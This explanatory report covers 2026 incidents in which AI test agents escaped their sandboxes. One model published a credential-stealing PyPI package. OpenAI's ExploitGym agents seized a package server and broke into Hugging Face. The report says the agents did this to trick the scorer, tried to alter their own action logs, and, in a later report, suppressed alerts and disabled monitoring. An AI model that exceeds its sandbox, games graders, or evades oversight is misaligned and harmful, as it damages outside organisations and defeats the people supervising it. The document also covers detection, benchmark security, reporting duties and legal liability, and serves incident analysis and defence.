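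The model found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, after working hard to get the email address it needed for an account. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

One of those systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into one of the company's databases. The company had apparently assumed that installing the packages was safe. It should have installed them on a machine with no useful credentials, as a hosting platform should when it opens strangers' files. PyPI's security systems removed the package.

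In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, but after more study it became much more concerned about the model's behaviour. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company still believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test machines had been properly isolated.

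OpenAI's agents may have done something similar on a larger scale. According to The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026), a group of AI researchers believes that on May 11 the agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, the main public collection of Ruby packages. This attribution comes from outside OpenAI, so it is much less certain than Anthropic's account of its own model.

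Blocking outgoing connections is the simplest protection against both kinds of upload. A mirror that only fetches packages would let a machine install software but not publish any. Instructions are a weaker protection. Anthropic had incorrectly told its models that they had no internet access. It now advises testers to phrase such limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of as statements about the environment.

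Anthropic also asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to keep the model's access keys outside the sandbox, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers should confirm that each task can be solved, because impossible tasks encourage the kind of cheating OpenAI saw with ExploitGym.

### Where to keep test answers

The theft of CyberGym's files showed that a benchmark's private answers can be worth stealing even if they have no value to an ordinary criminal. Benchmark makers can protect the answers best by keeping them on their own machine and scoring the results that labs send in. A break-in at the hosting platform then reveals only the questions. But someone has to maintain the scoring service for years, which a small academic group may not be able to do. This approach also doesn't suit tests in which the model has to work with the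 private files directly.

Another option is to encrypt the answers before uploading them and keep the key somewhere else. An intruder who copied the file would get nothing useful. But the platform couldn't preview the answers or use them to run a leaderboard, and every lab that wanted to score its own models would need the key, which could then leak from any of them.

Some benchmarks could store fingerprints of the answers instead of the answers themselves. A scoring program would calculate the fingerprint of a model's answer and check whether it matches the stored one. This works well for the long random codes used in many hacking tests, but badly for short answers, which an attacker can find by trying every possibility. If the answer is a year between 1900 and 2026, there are only 127 possibilities to try.

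A model being tested may also be able to reach answers stored on a lab's own machines. A lab that downloads the answers to score a test quickly should keep them on a machine the model can't reach. The scoring machine should receive the model's finished answer and send back only a score, after the test has ended.

### What outside standards ask about suppliers

Several outside bodies have published security advice for AI labs. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to stop the most capable states even when they make stealing the weights a top priority.

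The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures apply to the makers of the most capable models. The two American documents in the table are also voluntary. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published advice on developing AI software, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published advice on deploying AI systems.

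| Standard | Main concern | What it asks about suppliers and outside material |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Theft of model weights | Treat suppliers as a possible route for thieves, including outside code, equipment and companies with access to the lab's information |
| EU code of practice | Severe risks from the most capable models, including theft of their weights | Check the background of contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and check training data for tampering |
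| NIST's advice for AI software | Secure development | Verify the origin, integrity and security of outside models and data before using them |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Secure use of AI systems made by others | Inspect outside models in a separate, secure area before using them in the organisation's main systems |

NIST and CISA give the most direct advice about downloaded models, which is the subject OpenAI and Anthropic have published least about. The EU code reflects the lessons of July 2026 more closely because it also calls for running models in isolated environments so that they can't copy themselves out.

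RAND's levels are harder to apply to the Artifactory case because they rank defences by the strength of the thief a lab expects and focus on protecting the weights. OpenAI's agents were already inside the lab's systems and were looking for test answers. Some of the same measures, such as strict limits on outgoing connections, would have helped, but a lab could guard its weights very well and still let a test agent attack someone else.

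The advice in the table might not have led a lab to question its package mirror. OpenAI obtained Artifactory from an established supplier, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the software before OpenAI installed it, so it would have passed a check of its origin and integrity. The danger came from giving untrusted agents constant access to the server and a shared credential that could write to it.

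## Detecting, reporting and answering for an incident

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before their agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026. They didn't learn that the agents were behind the intrusion until July 20, a week after it ended, and they found out partly by chance.

### Who knew what, and when

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own announcements.

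| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken over the package server, then repaired it and resumed tests on July 7 | |
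| July 11–13 | Nobody noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Security tools produced alerts, and staff cut off the agents on July 13 |
| July 16 | | Announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data | |
| July 19 | Another alert led staff to stop the test | |
| July 20 | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Confirmed that it had already replaced two of them |
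| July 21 | Announced that its models were responsible | |
| July 27 | | Published its technical timeline |
| August 26 | Published its technical report, on the same day as METR and Redwood Research published theirs | |

Willison's timeline, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists the company's enquiry as a customer under July 16 instead of July 17.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to OpenAI's package server. The alert had no obvious connection with Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

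The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because the intruder it was investigating had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Neither company knew that they were investigating the same event until they compared evidence.

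OpenAI's description of the main model changed between its first statement and its technical report. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the July 21 statement, which called the model "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI described it as a research prototype of comparable scale that the company had never intended to release. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using that family of models, but on July 29 staff found one more version still running.

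The METR and Redwood researchers also disagreed with both companies about the agents' motive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes them as saying that the agents could produce a correct answer to any ExploitGym task before they attacked. The agents lacked a way to get the automatic scorer to accept that they had earned the answers honestly. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

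This explanation is probably better than the simpler one, that the agents were looking for the answers, because the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did on its systems.

### Why the warnings led to so little

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them soon enough to recognise that they were part of a single intrusion. Hugging Face's first announcement was more flattering, because it credited an AI system that sorts alerts with connecting the signals and revealing the attack. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection late.

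The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday, which probably slowed the response, and the company cut them off on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents also disguised the data they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face identified after it worked out the encoding. Much of their traffic went through well-known public websites, which security filters tend to allow.

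OpenAI had much more time to act. The June 27 alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to find out which are open. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. So two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, the responders already understood much of what was happening.

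OpenAI doesn't explain why its on-call staff let the test continue. They may have expected agents in a hacking test to behave like this and assumed the sandbox would contain any damage. A different team had seen agents reach the internet a month earlier, which should have cast doubt on that assumption, but it isn't clear that the on-call staff knew.

The evidence was stronger on July 5, when staff could see that agents had created an unauthorised account and taken administrative control of the server, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the message board. The company seems to have treated the takeover mainly as a weakness in its software, although it was also evidence of how its agents would act if they found another.

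OpenAI's explanation is that unexpected behaviour by agents doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing rules about which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a point Axios highlighted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

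The account of these missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood to study only July 7 to 13, so their review doesn't cover the decisions OpenAI staff made in May, June and early July.

### Whether OpenAI's new monitoring would have caught the attack

OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI to check a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons through a task before acting, for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security controls. Before the attack, OpenAI used such monitoring mostly on agents that write code for its own staff, and much less on research tests.

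Some evidence supports the claim. OpenAI found that the agents were very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. It also says that the agents' attempts to alter records did not affect the logs its monitors read, and that there was little evidence of agents trying to deceive human reviewers.

But OpenAI made this judgement itself, after it knew what the agents had done and had improved its methods for finding that behaviour. It does not give a false alarm rate. Suppose the system wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000. A million harmless runs would produce 100 false alarms, which would take 50 hours to check at half an hour each. Staff who check many false alarms may become slower to believe a real one.

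An earlier alarm would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on June 27. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In August it was still building a system to stop a test automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

More capable agents may also be harder to monitor. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

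### The commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face began its investigation with more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, and it wanted AI models to do most of the reading. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and pieces of harmful code. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

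Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines to decode the agents' hidden data and reconstruct the timeline, and says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

Providers have good reasons to make their commercial models refuse such requests. Explaining how a piece of attack code works can help a defender block it, but it can also help a criminal repair or reuse it. A provider usually sees only the text a user sends, and any attacker can claim to be investigating a break-in. If a model accepted that claim without proof, its filter would prevent very little misuse.

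A refusal mainly delays people who follow the rules. An attacker can use an open-weight model with no filter, and in this case the attacking agents' filters were off. Willison called the incident the strongest case so far that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software, but Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Verified access would partly address both concerns. A provider could check a security team's identity and purpose in advance, then relax the filters for that team and log its activity. This would have suited Hugging Face, a well-known company that could have passed such a check long before July. It would be less useful to a small firm that has no need for a forensic investigator until someone breaks in. A stolen login to a verified account would also be valuable to criminals, so the provider would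 need to require more than an access token.

Hugging Face said in July that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned. It advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run on their own machines and to test it before an emergency, which they can do whatever those providers decide. Keeping a copy somewhere safe would also be sensible, because the platform that distributes the model could itself be under attack.

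### What a platform's customers need after a breach

Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. That was reasonable for a first warning, but a lab with hundreds of tokens also needs to know which ones to replace first.

A lab should first replace the tokens that can change its public models, then the secrets it has stored on the platform, such as those in the settings of a Hugging Face Space. These secrets often include keys to other companies' services, which the lab has to replace on those services. In 2024, Hugging Face suspected that an intruder had read Space secrets. Tokens that can only read public files can wait.

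Creating a new token doesn't disable the old one, so the lab must also delete the old token once its programs have stopped using it.

Customers also need to know what happened to their files. The table shows the evidence that would answer their main questions.

| Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Did anyone use my tokens? | The platform's record of when each token was used and from where |
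| Did anyone change the files I published? | Fingerprints that I recorded before the breach and kept somewhere else |
| Did I download an altered file? | A comparison of my copy's fingerprint with one obtained directly from the publisher |
| Did anyone copy my private files? | The platform's record of every time someone opened them, including through its own internal credentials |

A lab that has kept its original files can check for changes itself. It should start with files that people downloaded between July 11 and 13, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. If it has no originals, it can compare the current files with the repository's version history, but that history is stored on the breached platform.

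Customers can't check for copying in the same way, because copying a file leaves it unchanged. They have to rely on the platform having kept records, including records of its own internal access. Dubach also warns against reading too much into limited findings. A company can show that it released no altered package even though an intruder had permission to change its code, and logs that show no bulk copying don't prove that no data was taken.

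Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days after it cut off the agents, while it was still investigating whether they had reached customers' data. It published a fuller answer 11 days later. Dubach thinks the first notice expressed the right degree of certainty. Waiting for the fuller answer would have left users with exposed tokens for another 11 days.

Some victims find out only if the lab tells them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed old test records and discovered that its models had broken into three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026).

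### Legal duties to report

The European Union and California both require the makers of the most capable models to report some incidents, but neither set of rules fits the July intrusion well.

Under the EU's AI Act, these companies must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific about hacking, and says signatories should send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. For OpenAI, that period would have started on July 20. It is less clear how far the duty covers a research model that a company never intended to sell, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack.

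California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, which didn't happen here. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

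OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the test's scorer. The company had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. A lawyer could still argue that cheating on a benchmark doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. One of the most serious known cases of a lab losing control of its agents may therefore have fallen outside the state's reporting rule.

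### Inquiries and California's lawsuit

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week that the company published its technical report. Axios reported that other states had asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission has been investigating OpenAI and other leading labs.

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company in a San Francisco court on November 16, relying on two broad laws instead of the state's AI rules. He alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. He also argues that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

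Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's record of the warnings on June 27 and July 5 is likely to be important evidence for this claim.

Bonta also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from a minor sandbox breach to another attack like the one in July. Outsiders can't tell, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office the details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts"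 and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. This is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, but it does little to rebut the claim that OpenAI ignored its own warnings. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

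The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, though it could count violations in other ways. Bonta's other requests matter more to OpenAI. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court has not yet ruled on these requests or the penalties.

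### Whether US computer-crime law applies

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would be committing a crime under it. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and the law was written with human intentions in mind.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the CFAA might still apply, because one of its provisions covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They suggest it could be reckless to turn off a highly capable model's safeguards and give it a hacking task while it still has some connection to the outside world. Cohen and colleagues have a reason to take this risk seriously, since they advise companies facing such claims.

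A prosecutor would have to prove that the access was intentional, although recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI deliberately ran a risky test, but there is no sign that anyone there meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. The warnings in June and July could help show that the company was reckless, but they would not establish that it intended the access.

Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988 and that spread much further than he expected. A court upheld his conviction although he hadn't intended the damage, but he had deliberately written the worm to enter other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues also cite a civil case in which Porsche deliberately sent cars a software update that allegedly caused unintended damage. Both cases support liability for unexpected damage after deliberate access,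 but OpenAI would say that it never chose to access Hugging Face.

A more recent ruling could help either side. Amazon had tried to stop the AI company Perplexity from letting its agent use Amazon's website on customers' behalf. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found that the customer who gave the agent its task, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. In the July test, OpenAI both built the agents and gave them their task, so a prosecutor could argue that it was in the customer's position. OpenAI could answer that Perplexity's customers asked the agent to visit Amazon, while its own staff had not asked the agents to access Hugging Face. The court also urged caution about extending the CFAA to new technologies.

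In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. The order could make an investigation more likely, but it doesn't change what a prosecutor has to prove.

Hugging Face or another victim might have an easier case in civil court. The CFAA lets people sue for losses, though they would face the same argument about intent. A negligence claim would instead depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the decision to continue after June 27 could be very damaging. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Perplexity ruling doesn't protect AI companies from claims of this kind or from claims for breach of contract.

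Cohen and colleagues advise labs to record why they turned off each safeguard, what they relied on to contain the model, and who approved the decision. A lab could use this record to show a court that it took the risk seriously. But the record could also be evidence that staff knew about a danger and carried on, so it protects the lab only if staff act on the dangers they record.

Britain's law has a similar gap. Its Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm. An offence based on recklessness would avoid the argument over what a lab intended. Lawmakers would have to define it narrowly, because security researchers also build and test tools that can break into computers, most of them to make those computers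 safer.
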